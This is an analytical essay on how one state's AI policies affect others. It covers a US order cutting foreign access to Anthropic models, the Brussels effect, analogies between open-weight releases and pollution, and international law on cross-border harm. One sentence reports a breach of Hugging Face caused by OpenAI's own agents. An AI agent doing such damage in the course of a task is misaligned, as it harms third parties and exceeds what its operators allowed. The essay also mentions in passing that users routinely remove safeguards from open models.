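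Britain's AISI had tested both models before their release, and the government had used what it learned to advise companies on their defences. But knowing a model's risks doesn't help a country restore access to it. The minister also pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, shows that the aim was to supply technologies "that no one else can live without". This strategy is meant to give Britain something to bargain with next time. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted a British model instead, and thought that a team could train one for millions of pounds.

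The European Union was in a weaker position. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had just proposed tripling Europe's data centre capacity, but this would take five to seven years, and Europe would still be exposed if the new data centres ran American services. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting data and computers in France would not prevent a foreign shutdown.

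Most users switched to another model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the published Chinese models were still available. A British MP, Al Carns, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but it had been out for only three days, so hospitals had had little time to reorganise their work around it.

Defenders who needed Mythos 5 lost more. The approved American organisations got it back after two weeks, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing it until September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes the September start to months of talks, so the June order can't have caused the whole delay. Still, European defenders went without the model for much longer than 18 days.

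The order also affected arguments about regulation elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own capable AI. But a member of the House of Lords used the same episode to ask for a legal power to delay dangerous models. Strict rules in one country can therefore create competitive pressure for looser rules in another, but a government that already wanted stricter rules can also cite them in support.

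Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

### Strict rules that travel through markets

Like the American order on exports, a strict rule on what may enter a large market can affect other states. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. The EU regulates products sold in Europe, and companies often find it cheapest to follow the European rules everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect, and the effect becomes de jure when other governments then copy the rules into their own laws.

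Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, and its officials must be willing to adopt strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making separate versions of the product for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

An invented example shows why this last condition matters. Suppose a developer earns 20 in the EU and would spend 5 on meeting its rules. The developer would lose 3 in sales elsewhere if it applied the rules worldwide, or spend 8 if it kept a separate EU version, so it applies the rules worldwide. If it would lose 10 in sales elsewhere instead of 3, it would make two versions. If compliance cost 18 instead of 5, it would leave the EU market. The developer's product follows the EU rules in State B, which is outside the EU, only in the first case.

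B may be pleased, because it gets the protection without paying for a regulator. But suppose B has few doctors and wants chatbots to answer medical questions more freely than European rules allow. It can permit this by law, but it can't make a foreign company build the freer version. B then has an option in law that it can't use in practice, as might also happen after a permissive choice abroad.

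In 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the Act would have both de facto and de jure effects outside the EU. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems.

Nobody can yet test that part of the forecast properly, because the EU moved to postpone the high-risk duties. The rules for general-purpose models provide some evidence. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, while Meta refused. These four companies publish safety policies that cover their models everywhere. But many of them had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, so the EU is not solely responsible for them.

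Companies have also treated Europe as a separate market more readily than a strong Brussels effect would imply. Meta's licences for its Llama models that process images did not grant rights to people and companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe until 2025. Meta's decision mainly concerned data protection and Apple's mainly concerned competition law, rather than the AI Act, but both companies found it practical to serve Europe on different terms.

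The de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws, has been real but uneven. South Korea's law and a 2024 Colorado law impose special duties on riskier uses of AI, much as the EU does. But South Korea kept its penalties light, and Colorado postponed its law before it took effect.

Bradford's last condition also explains why the June order affected Americans. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, so it applied the order to everyone. The new filter spread in the same way.

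### Who is restricting whom

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to describing effects like these as something A does to B. One of his examples is an 1879 English court case about a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The confectioner had used the machinery for many years without trouble, until the doctor built a consulting room against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen. Coase pointed out that the court harmed the confectioner by protecting the doctor, and that the noise was a problem only because both of them wanted to use the same place. Coase thought the court had to decide which harm was more important to avoid.

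Externalities are reciprocal, because protecting one state from another's choices restricts the other state. Calling something an externality therefore doesn't settle which state should give way. For example, letting country A publish a model's weights leaves country B's hospitals at risk, but requiring A to keep them private prevents A's researchers from using them. Similarly, guaranteeing foreigners access to Fable 5 would have restricted the United States, which feared that hostile intelligence services would be among the users.

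Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient result no matter which of them had the legal right. Suppose that publishing is worth 30 to A but would do 50 of damage to B's hospitals, and that B could prevent this damage by spending 20 on security. The best result is for A to publish and the hospitals to improve their security, a net gain of 10. If B has the right to stop the release, A can pay for the security and still gain from publishing. If A has the right to publish, B pays. But if A has that right and B can't afford the security, the hospitals suffer the damage and the two states together end up 20 worse off than if A had published nothing. When a state is poor, who has the right at the start can determine what happens as well as who pays.

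Two sides aren't morally equal just because each limits the other's options. A law against burglary restricts burglars, but nobody weighs their losses against those of householders, because householders already have a right to their belongings. Anyone deciding between two sides first has to know what each is entitled to.

### Lost compared with what?

Whether B has lost an option also depends on the baseline for comparison. This could be the options B had the day before A's decision, or the options B would have had if A had decided the opposite.

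| A's decision | Compared with the day before | Compared with the opposite decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw a hosted model | B loses the model | B loses the model |
| Never offer the hosted model | B loses nothing | B goes without the model |
| Publish the weights | B loses the chance to wait but gains a model it can run | The same |
| Keep the weights private | B loses nothing | B keeps the chance to wait but goes without a model it could run |

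If B never had the model, it has lost an option only on the second baseline. On 8 June, no member of the public in Britain had Fable 5. If the United States had forbidden its release that day, Britain would have been in the same position as on 13 June, but with much less reason to feel that something had been taken away. The first baseline fits that feeling, but it also gives a government a reason to restrict models before foreigners have seen them, when those foreigners would be least likely to complain.

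The second baseline removes that incentive, but under it almost every policy counts as a loss for another state. B loses the chance to wait if A publishes a model, and loses a free model if A doesn't. Because A would take an option from B either way, B couldn't object to one policy merely because it removed an option.

Regnier's statement relied on a different comparison, between foreign partners and Americans. The order's wording discriminated from the start, but this made little difference for two weeks because Americans had no access either. From 26 June the order also discriminated in practice, because the approved organisations had Mythos 5 and ENISA did not.

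In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. Britain lost nothing it already had, but its policy had come to depend on AISI testing Anthropic's models before release, as it had done with earlier ones. The report described officials' fears of a wider protectionist shift, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether American policy had anything to do with its decision.

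B's narrower claims, about avoidable danger and invited reliance, are stronger than claims based on either of the first two baselines, and they hold however strict or permissive A's general policy is. Neither baseline shows what B is owed. B can hardly claim a world in which A publishes nothing, because that would let B forbid translation tools and cassava detectors along with hacking models, against the wishes of the people who use them, some of whom live in B. B also has no general claim to whatever A's companies build.

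### Whether the affected can leave

The main argument for judging permissive states more severely is that their choices are harder for others to escape. A company that dislikes the EU's rules can stop selling in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models, and people in Brazil can go on using its products. The strict state has only set conditions for entering its own market, and no company has to accept them. But B can't avoid the effects of published weights, because attackers abroad can use them whatever B's law says.

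This argument works for rules about entering a market, at least where companies find it practical to treat that market separately. It fails for the June order. Anthropic couldn't quickly leave the United States, and foreigners couldn't escape the order by moving, since it covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. B's government was in much the same position as it would be after a release, because someone else had made a decision that no law B could pass would undo.

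Foreign users could get around the order by turning to other models. Similarly, a state exposed to published weights can partly protect itself by repairing its software. How much either option helps depends on what it costs and how well it works. A chatbot released three days earlier is easy to replace. But if Washington had withdrawn every leading American model, including GPT-5.5, other states would have depended mainly on Chinese open-weight models, which China's permissive policy made available but which trailed by some months in hacking ability.

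Strict rules can have unintended effects on third countries, just as permissive ones can. The United States has considered restricting its own use of Chinese models. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that if the United States asked allies to do the same, one government would control both their main supply of models and their fallback. Countries also need chips to run downloaded models, and the American chip rule of November 2026, although aimed at Chinese companies, requires new licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

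Reversibility is a better reason than exit for treating restrictive and permissive choices differently, since Lutnick could restore access to Fable 5 with a letter but could not have recalled published weights. But waiting for a restriction to be lifted can also do lasting damage. And a government that can lift a restriction at any time can usually reimpose it at any time, so lifting it gives only partial relief to a state that objects to domination.

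With enough time and money, states can also build their own alternatives to technology that another country controls. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because it worried that the United States might deny others its GPS signal. The EU committed to the project in the early 2000s, and Galileo's first services began in December 2016.

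## Where the comparison with pollution holds and where it fails

Cross-border pollution is the usual example of a domestic choice that other states cannot escape, because no state can build its own atmosphere the way Europe could pay for its own satellites. Writers on AI often draw on this example. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that after DeepSeek's open release, arms-control methods are no longer enough to stop people from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. They want governments to treat the risk as an externality, with taxes and trade clubs like those economists have proposed for carbon. Whether that would work depends on how closely publishing a model resembles emitting carbon dioxide.

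### Why states emit too much

The marginal damage of a pollutant is the harm that one more unit does. Suppose one more tonne of carbon dioxide does 50 dollars of damage worldwide. A factory emits 100 tonnes, and could avoid 40 of them for 30 dollars each and the other 60 for 70 dollars each. Without a tax, it avoids none. With a tax of 50 dollars a tonne, it avoids the 40 and pays the tax on the other 60. This is the best result for the world, because avoiding those 60 would cost more than the damage they do. Economists call a tax equal to marginal damage a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. To set it, a government needs to know the damage per tonne and the number of tonnes, but not what it costs each factory to cut emissions.

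A government that considers only its own residents will set a carbon tax too low. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses a model to show how much too low. In the model, countries differ only in size, and each suffers damage in proportion to its share of world output. The efficient tax equals the worldwide damage per tonne, γ, but a country with share θ does best for itself by charging θγ. If γ is 50 dollars, ten equal countries would each charge 5 dollars. Real countries are unequal, and their average tax, weighted by size, would be γ times the sum of their squared shares. That sum is about 0.12, so countries acting alone would charge on average about 12 per cent of the efficient tax.

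A treaty could raise the carbon price, but no country has to sign it, and a country that stays out still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, each charging 10 dollars a tonne. Barrett (1994) had found that treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share the resource.

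Cutting emissions in one place can also raise them in another, which economists call leakage. If Europe burns less oil, for example, the world price falls and other countries burn more.

### What carries over to AI

The costs of a model release also fall partly on outsiders. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists cyberattacks among AI externalities. Developers profit from powerful models, while other firms, governments and infrastructure operators bear the damage from attacks and pay for extra security. If a release does $100 million of damage and a tenth of it falls on state A, a self-interested government in A counts only $10 million of it. A's share of the damage may differ from its share of world output, since a well-defended state suffers less.

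*AI Governance* (Dafoe) recommends first asking how far an externality spreads, because an institution has to reach as far as the effects it is supposed to manage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, applies a similar test to past regulation. Governments could regulate pesticides, buildings and seat belts largely within their own borders, whereas computing technologies, climate impacts and biological threats cross borders. The report adds that a seat belt protects its wearer, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once AI is in wide use.

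In both AI and climate policy, one state's lack of restraint can undo another's restraint. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says that most states are wary of regulating AI partly because they fear driving innovation elsewhere, and it treats the climate crisis as the clearest example of states failing to act together. But when one country cuts emissions, any resulting rise abroad usually cancels only part of the cut, while the foreign release of a comparable model can cancel the whole benefit of withholding one.

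AI policy may have an advantage over climate policy because its benefits could arrive sooner. Nordhaus points out that the present generation pays for cutting emissions and later generations get most of the benefit. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* contrasts climate risks, which are greatest decades or centuries from now, with AI catastrophes that some experts expect within several years. A government that delays a hacking tool could therefore see fewer attacks before the next election. But governments also have less time to negotiate, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI involves more diverse actors than climate policy and affects competition more immediately.

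### Tonnes and copies

In Nordhaus's model, damage is proportional to total emissions. Some effects of AI are like this, particularly actual pollution. A data centre that uses twice as much electricity from a coal plant causes about twice the emissions. Faivre and Cen distinguish this kind of harm, which grows with use, from the irreversible harm of making a powerful model available to everyone without safeguards. They conclude that a tax on the second kind should fall early, close to the activity that creates the danger.

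The harm from a model doesn't grow with each copy the way the harm from pollution often grows with each tonne. A gang that already has the weights gains nothing from a second copy. The number of gangs with the weights does matter, but anyone with a copy can make more, so halving downloads would probably stop only the least determined users. Some pollutants behave similarly. Once fertiliser from farms has killed the fish in a lake, another tonne does little further damage, and one farm that stops using fertiliser saves no fish if the others still pollute the lake enough to kill them.

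Pollutants also differ in how long they last. Sulphur dioxide leaves the lower atmosphere within days, so a state can end most of the harm by stopping its emissions. Carbon dioxide is much more like a published model, because a substantial part of what a power station emits today will still be in the air centuries from now.

Even here the comparison is imperfect. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, though at great expense, and removing half of the excess would help considerably, whereas deleting half the copies of a model would do almost no good. But a published model can become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find, even if its weights never change, while carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for as long as it stays in the air.

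### Cutting emissions and blocking a release

Suppose state A emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, each causing 50 dollars of damage. Halving its emissions prevents 2,500 dollars of damage. Apart from leakage, this amount is about the same whether state C emits nothing or a million tonnes.

Suppose a company in country A wants to publish a model that would do 100 million dollars of damage, spread evenly over the next year, if nobody else published anything comparable. How much of that damage A can prevent depends on what happens elsewhere and on when A acts.

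| A's decision | Circumstances | Damage prevented in the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the release | Nothing comparable exists | Nearly all of the 100 million dollars |
| Block the release | C's company has already published an equal model | Almost none |
| Block the release | C's company publishes an equal model after six months | About 50 million dollars |
| Allow it, then have the weights withdrawn after a month | Attackers responsible for 90 per cent of the later damage already have copies | About 9 million dollars |

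The combined savings from blocking releases also don't equal the sum of what each country would save alone. If A and C each halve emissions of 100 tonnes, each saves 2,500 dollars and together they save 5,000. If each has a company ready to publish the same model, either country saves almost nothing by blocking its own company's release alone, but together they save nearly 100 million dollars by blocking both. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines the result.

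Free-riding works differently for AI models than for carbon. A country can keep burning coal and still benefit from its neighbours' cuts, but a state that publishes a dangerous model loses the delay that other states' restraint would have given it. Suppose publication would cause 10 million dollars of damage in each of ten states. If publishing is worth less than 10 million to state A, it will hold back as long as it trusts the other nine to do the same. Once one of them publishes, A can no longer avoid the damage, so it will publish for any gain at all. Some states therefore need only an assurance that the others will hold back, which would not be enough for carbon because a country can gain by polluting even when others cut. But if publishing is worth 20 million to A, it will publish whatever the others do, because the gain exceeds its own damage and it ignores the 90 million that falls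 on the other states.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), argues more pessimistically that cooperation on climate gets easier as the damage becomes visible and polluting becomes less profitable, whereas each country always does better by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It gives three reasons: AI capability does not run out with use, the race may have only one round, and rivals can't see each other's lead or safety failures. This argument is reasonable for a secret race with a single winner. It applies less well to open releases, which happen in public every few months and also give the model to the publisher's rivals.

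The example also assumes that a substitute is equally good for everyone. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than hosted models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. GPT-5 was a good substitute for a student or a small company, but a worse one for an attacker whose account OpenAI would have closed. The essay itself criticizes such caution for relying on speculative risks and keeping the best models behind paywalls.

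### Attackers, benefits and defences

Carbon dioxide warms the planet without anyone making a further decision, but a published hacking tool does harm only when somebody uses it. The damage from a release therefore depends on how many people want to attack, how much they expect to earn and how likely the police are to catch them. B could reduce the harm by arresting a gang or by banning ransom payments, which would make attacks less profitable.

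The extra decision also makes it harder to say who should pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company may be fairly clearly liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The breach of Hugging Face is simpler and more like a chemical spill from an identifiable factory, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage.

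Pollution usually comes from making something useful, but the harm can often be separated from the benefit. A filter on a power station, for example, removes much of the soot and leaves the electricity. No such filter exists for the weights of a model that finds software flaws, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Sulphur pollution is a closer comparison, because the same particles that damage people's lungs also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When ships had to switch to cleaner fuel in 2020, the air became healthier but this cooling weakened slightly.

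An open release also gives much of its benefit to outsiders free. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes language models as having immense positive externalities, such as the spread of knowledge and innovation, and negative ones, such as misinformation. A government that taxed only the damage would discourage some releases that benefit the world. Suppose a release does 100 million dollars of damage abroad and 130 million of good. The corrective tax is then minus 30 million dollars, which is a subsidy. Hospitals that suffered attacks would get none of this money unless somebody decided to compensate them.

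Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* emphasises these benefits, and compares today's worries with politicians' fears that encryption would help criminals in the early days of the commercial internet. The benefits and harms of encryption are hard to separate. But encryption mainly protects information, so its success is weak evidence about a tool that is as useful for attack as for protection.

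Pollution and AI also differ in how far one country's defences protect others. A Dutch sea wall does nothing for Bangladesh, but when one country writes a repair for a widely used program, the repair protects every country that installs it, and copying it costs almost nothing. A might therefore reduce the damage from its releases more cheaply by paying for repairs abroad than by forbidding publication, at least when the danger is hacking. Defences against biological weapons are more like sea walls, because each country needs its own vaccines, stockpiles and hospital beds.

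Unlike the sea, attackers can also respond to defences. If one hospital improves its security, a gang may attack a weaker one instead. Some defensive spending therefore moves the damage to someone else, often a poorer state.

### What the remedies would need

A tax has to be based on something measurable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions taxes on data centres' electricity, on the carbon emissions from AI and on the number of computing operations, as well as a "token tax" on the text that models produce for paying users. All of these can be measured, and taxing them could reduce waste, which is the paper's aim. But none of them measures the harm from a release, since a small model that is good at hacking may need less computing than a large, harmless one. A token tax might even make matters worse, because governments could collect it from companies that host models but not from people running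 private copies, which would encourage users to move to copies that nobody monitors.

The government would therefore have to charge the developer at the time of publication. Pan and Cheng propose a global tax based on a model's evaluated potential to contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They expect that a moderate tax would not hold back innovation, since DeepSeek's methods had cut the cost of language models by as much as 96 per cent. But they concede that people do not fully understand these risks and may be unable to quantify them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) derive efficient Pigouvian taxes for AI while allowing for disagreement about the risk, and they also stress that such taxes would be hard to implement.

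The companies that would pay the tax also hold much of the relevant information. Bommasani and colleagues note that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative. University scientists could check the company's claims by studying the atmosphere themselves, but they can't study an unpublished AI model unless its developer gives them access. A tax would therefore need independent evaluators with a right to test models before release.

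Even with perfect information, the tax would face the problem of substitutes. If it equals marginal damage, the first company to publish a given capability owes nearly 100 million dollars and the second owes almost nothing. Every company would want another to publish first. A company in a state without the tax would readily do so, leaving companies elsewhere with almost no tax to pay. Charging all publishers the same amount would remove the reason to wait, but some would then pay for damage they did not add. Faivre and Cen mention the further risks that companies will move to low-tax jurisdictions or pay the tax and change nothing.

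**A cap** limits the total quantity and lets companies trade permits. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points to the European Union's carbon market. The emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent since it began in 2005. Christoph proposes a cap on the computing power used for high-stakes training runs. A developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing. This could slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but it would affect the publication of model weights only if developers who publish them also needed more permits. Christoph acknowledges that the comparison has limits, writing that "compute is not harm".

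Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide from Poland does the same damage as a tonne from Spain, so it doesn't matter who cuts emissions. Permits to publish models could not work the same way. The first permit used would make a capability public, so limiting the number of permits would not limit access to that capability. A workable limit would have to apply to the capability itself, and governments could raise it as defences improved. They would first have to agree on tests, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

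A fixed limit of this kind has precedents in environmental law. LPE Project's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* notes that American environmental statutes refer to eliminating pollution, or to limiting it as far as public health requires, and do not mention an economically optimal amount. The damage from a hacking model is very hard to price, so a rule based on whether hospitals are ready may be more practical than a tax.

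A border adjustment taxes imports for the carbon emitted in making them. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculate that the best possible border taxes, added to the carbon taxes that countries would choose for themselves, would cut global emissions by only a further 1.3 per cent. This reduction is 3.4 per cent of the further cut that globally optimal carbon pricing could achieve. One reason is that the taxes are based on an industry's average emissions, so a foreign company gains nothing by becoming cleaner. The taxes also do not cover goods that are not traded internationally, and they lower the price of energy in countries without a carbon tax.

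Published weights would be even harder to tax at a border. They do not pass through customs, and a percentage tariff on a free file raises no money. B could tax commercial products built on the model if it could identify them, but this would not affect attackers, who would have no such products to tax.

A trade penalty on other goods is more promising. In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, members charge a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that a club founded by the EU, the United States and China could cut global emissions by 28 per cent, or 68 per cent of what ideal carbon taxes would achieve. Without China as a founder, the cut would be 18.6 per cent. In both cases every country ends up joining, so the members never have to impose the tariffs.

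Pan and Cheng suggest an AI version of a climate club, with freer trade in chips for responsible developers and export controls or tariffs for those who neglect the risks. To prevent a release, the penalty would have to outweigh the release's value to the publishing state, and the state would have to believe beforehand that the penalty would be imposed. A state could not take back a published model by joining the club later, whereas a country that joins a climate club ten years late can still cut its future emissions. The American and Chinese governments would also have to be willing to punish each other, or to accept punishment by a group of importing countries.

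**Payment for restraint** has worked for some pollutants. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that included financial help for developing countries. In principle, B and its neighbours could pay a company in A to wait six months before publishing a model.

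Countries paying for a delay would need to be sure that the company would otherwise have published, and that the payment wouldn't tempt others to build dangerous models in order to be paid. They would also bear the risk that another company publishes an equal model. If C's company did so after one month, B would have paid for six months of delay and received only one. A contract that paid by the month and ended when a substitute appeared would protect B better, though the company would want a higher price for accepting the risk.

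The treaty's alternative technologies also have a rough counterpart in AI. Refrigerators worked just as well with chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer. A company can publish a version of its model without the hacking functions, as Tencent did with Hy4. This would preserve most of the benefits, but only for people who don't need those functions, and the method fails if attackers can cheaply train them back in.

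### Software flaws, disease and arms

Other comparisons fit some of the four channels better than pollution does.

| Channel | Pollution | Disclosure of software flaws | Infectious disease | Arms transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to harm | Good for many small risks that add up, poor for substitutes | Good, especially on timing | Good on shared defences | Good on misuse by the recipient |
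| Loss of enforcement | Fair: leakage weakens a strict state's policy | Poor | Good: the most careless state can endanger the rest | Fair: buyers may resell |
| Competitive pressure | Fair: strict states bear extra costs | Poor | Poor | Good for military rivalry |
| Loss of access | Poor | Poor | Fair: states may hoard vaccines | Good for hosted models, poor for published ones |

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later, often after 90 days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Arora, Telang and Xu derived the best length for this delay, and compares the maker's work on a fix with defenders' preparations before a model's release. It also cites a study by Shevlane and Dafoe that lists factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. These include whether attackers would have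 obtained the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can put a fix into use, questions that hardly arise with carbon emissions.

The comparison fails on repairs. One flaw normally has one responsible maker and one repair, and the published details are harmless once users have installed it. But a model might find thousands of flaws in the products of hundreds of makers, some of which no longer exist, so no single waiting period would suit them all.

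With infectious disease, a single careless country can endanger all the others. Smallpox disappeared only after every country had stopped its spread. Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, much as a hospital with good security is less likely to pass malicious software to its partners. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries responded with travel bans. If governments similarly punish every company or state that discloses an AI incident, they may hear about fewer incidents.

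Unlike a virus, however, an open model spreads because people choose to copy it, and its users would lose something if it disappeared. An open model that helps millions of people and injures a few is in some ways more like a vaccine. Tran examines schemes that compensate people for vaccine injuries and asks whether something similar could work for AI. The obstacle is that vaccination clearly serves the public, but it is less clear why taxpayers should cover the risks of a private company's technology. The argument for public money would be stronger for a free model that hospitals and schools use than for a commercial product.

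A state that relies on a hosted model is closest to the position of an arms buyer. An arms supplier chooses its customers, restricts resale and can stop delivering spare parts, so the buyer has to stay on good terms with the supplier's government. A country may also buy weapons mainly because a neighbouring rival has them.

The comparison with missiles is much weaker once a model's weights are published, because a missile sold to one army does not become available to every other army and gang. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same contrast with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. American export policy has reflected this difference by exempting published weights, whereas it would be strange to exempt a missile because its manufacturer was giving it away. According to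 *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department said it left published weights out of its January 2025 rule because their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks".

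## Whether international law on cross-border harm applies

The Commerce Department decided for itself how much weight to give those risks, including any that fell on other countries. International law may limit that freedom, because it has a rule against states letting their territory become a source of serious harm to other states. The best-known case on that rule is about pollution.

Starting in the 1920s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In the Trail Smelter award of 1941, the tribunal held that a country may not permit fumes from its territory to injure people or property in another, at least when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

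The Corfu Channel judgment of 1949 extended the rule beyond pollution. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The court held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States", so Albania owed Britain compensation even if it had not laid the mines.

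The ICJ, the United Nations' main court, drew on both cases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court applied the duty to prevent harm to greenhouse gases, which come from every country and often from private companies. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage by one country to another. The opinion isn't binding but carries a good deal of authority.

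State B could not rely on this opinion alone after an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals. The Court described a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and a hospital's computers are not part of the environment. B would have to invoke the broader Corfu Channel rule or persuade a court to extend the duty by analogy.

### A duty to make an effort

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it. If the state does so and the harm happens anyway, it has complied.

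According to the 2025 opinion, a state must make more effort to prevent harm when the harm is more likely or more serious, when the science is clearer, and when the state has more money and expertise. The Court called the standard for climate change stringent, partly because the reports of the UN's climate panel leave little doubt about the danger. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, but how much risk any particular release adds is much less settled than the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The UN has since set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, whose findings could make it harder for governments to claim that the risks are uncertain.

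A government can't defend itself by saying its own law allowed the activity. The classic authority is the dispute over the *Alabama*, a warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The ship left in 1862 to attack American merchant ships far from Britain. Britain argued that it had taken the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) recount that the arbitrators objected that a neutral state must amend its laws if they are inadequate. The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million.

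The *Alabama* may be a closer precedent for an open release than the smelter is. A private company made something dangerous, someone else used it, and the government that let it leave could not get it back. But the arbitrators applied duties of neutral countries in wartime that Britain and the United States had agreed on by treaty, and states have no similar agreement for AI models.

### An open release, element by element

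Suppose again that a company in state A publishes a hacking model. A gang in state C uses it to shut down hospitals in state B, and several patients die. Suppose also that a court is willing to apply the general rule to this kind of harm.

B would first need to show that the release created a risk of significant harm. Courts consider probability and severity together, so a small chance of a disaster can be enough. In the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm must be measurable and more than detectable but need not be serious, so deaths in intensive care would qualify.

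The climate opinion may also help B where many releases each add a little. The Court held that the combined acts of several states and companies can create a risk of significant harm, even if any one state's share is hard to identify. States must assess these cumulative effects. So if A knew that nine similar releases were coming, it couldn't dismiss a 3 per cent increase merely because it was small.

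The Commission judges **foreseeability** objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government can't avoid the duty by refusing to look. If the developer's own tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks, A would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable. It would have a better defence if nobody discovered this ability until months after release.

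The duty can also arise after an activity has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, which makes running it a risky activity. A published model might similarly become dangerous when someone finds a new method of directing it. A could not withdraw the model the way an owner can drain a reservoir, so it could only warn other states and help pay for repairs.

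Causation is the hardest element, because the gang itself decided to attack. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened without the conduct) from legal causation (whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). In Marques's view, an outsider who exploits a well-known weakness in an AI system doesn't usually break the chain of causation, although a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. By this reasoning, A could not argue that the gang broke the chain by removing the model's safeguards, since it is well known that users do this. However, Marques is writing about AI that states use in their own cyber operations. A did not build this model or attack anyone with it, and its only fault would be a failure to regulate.

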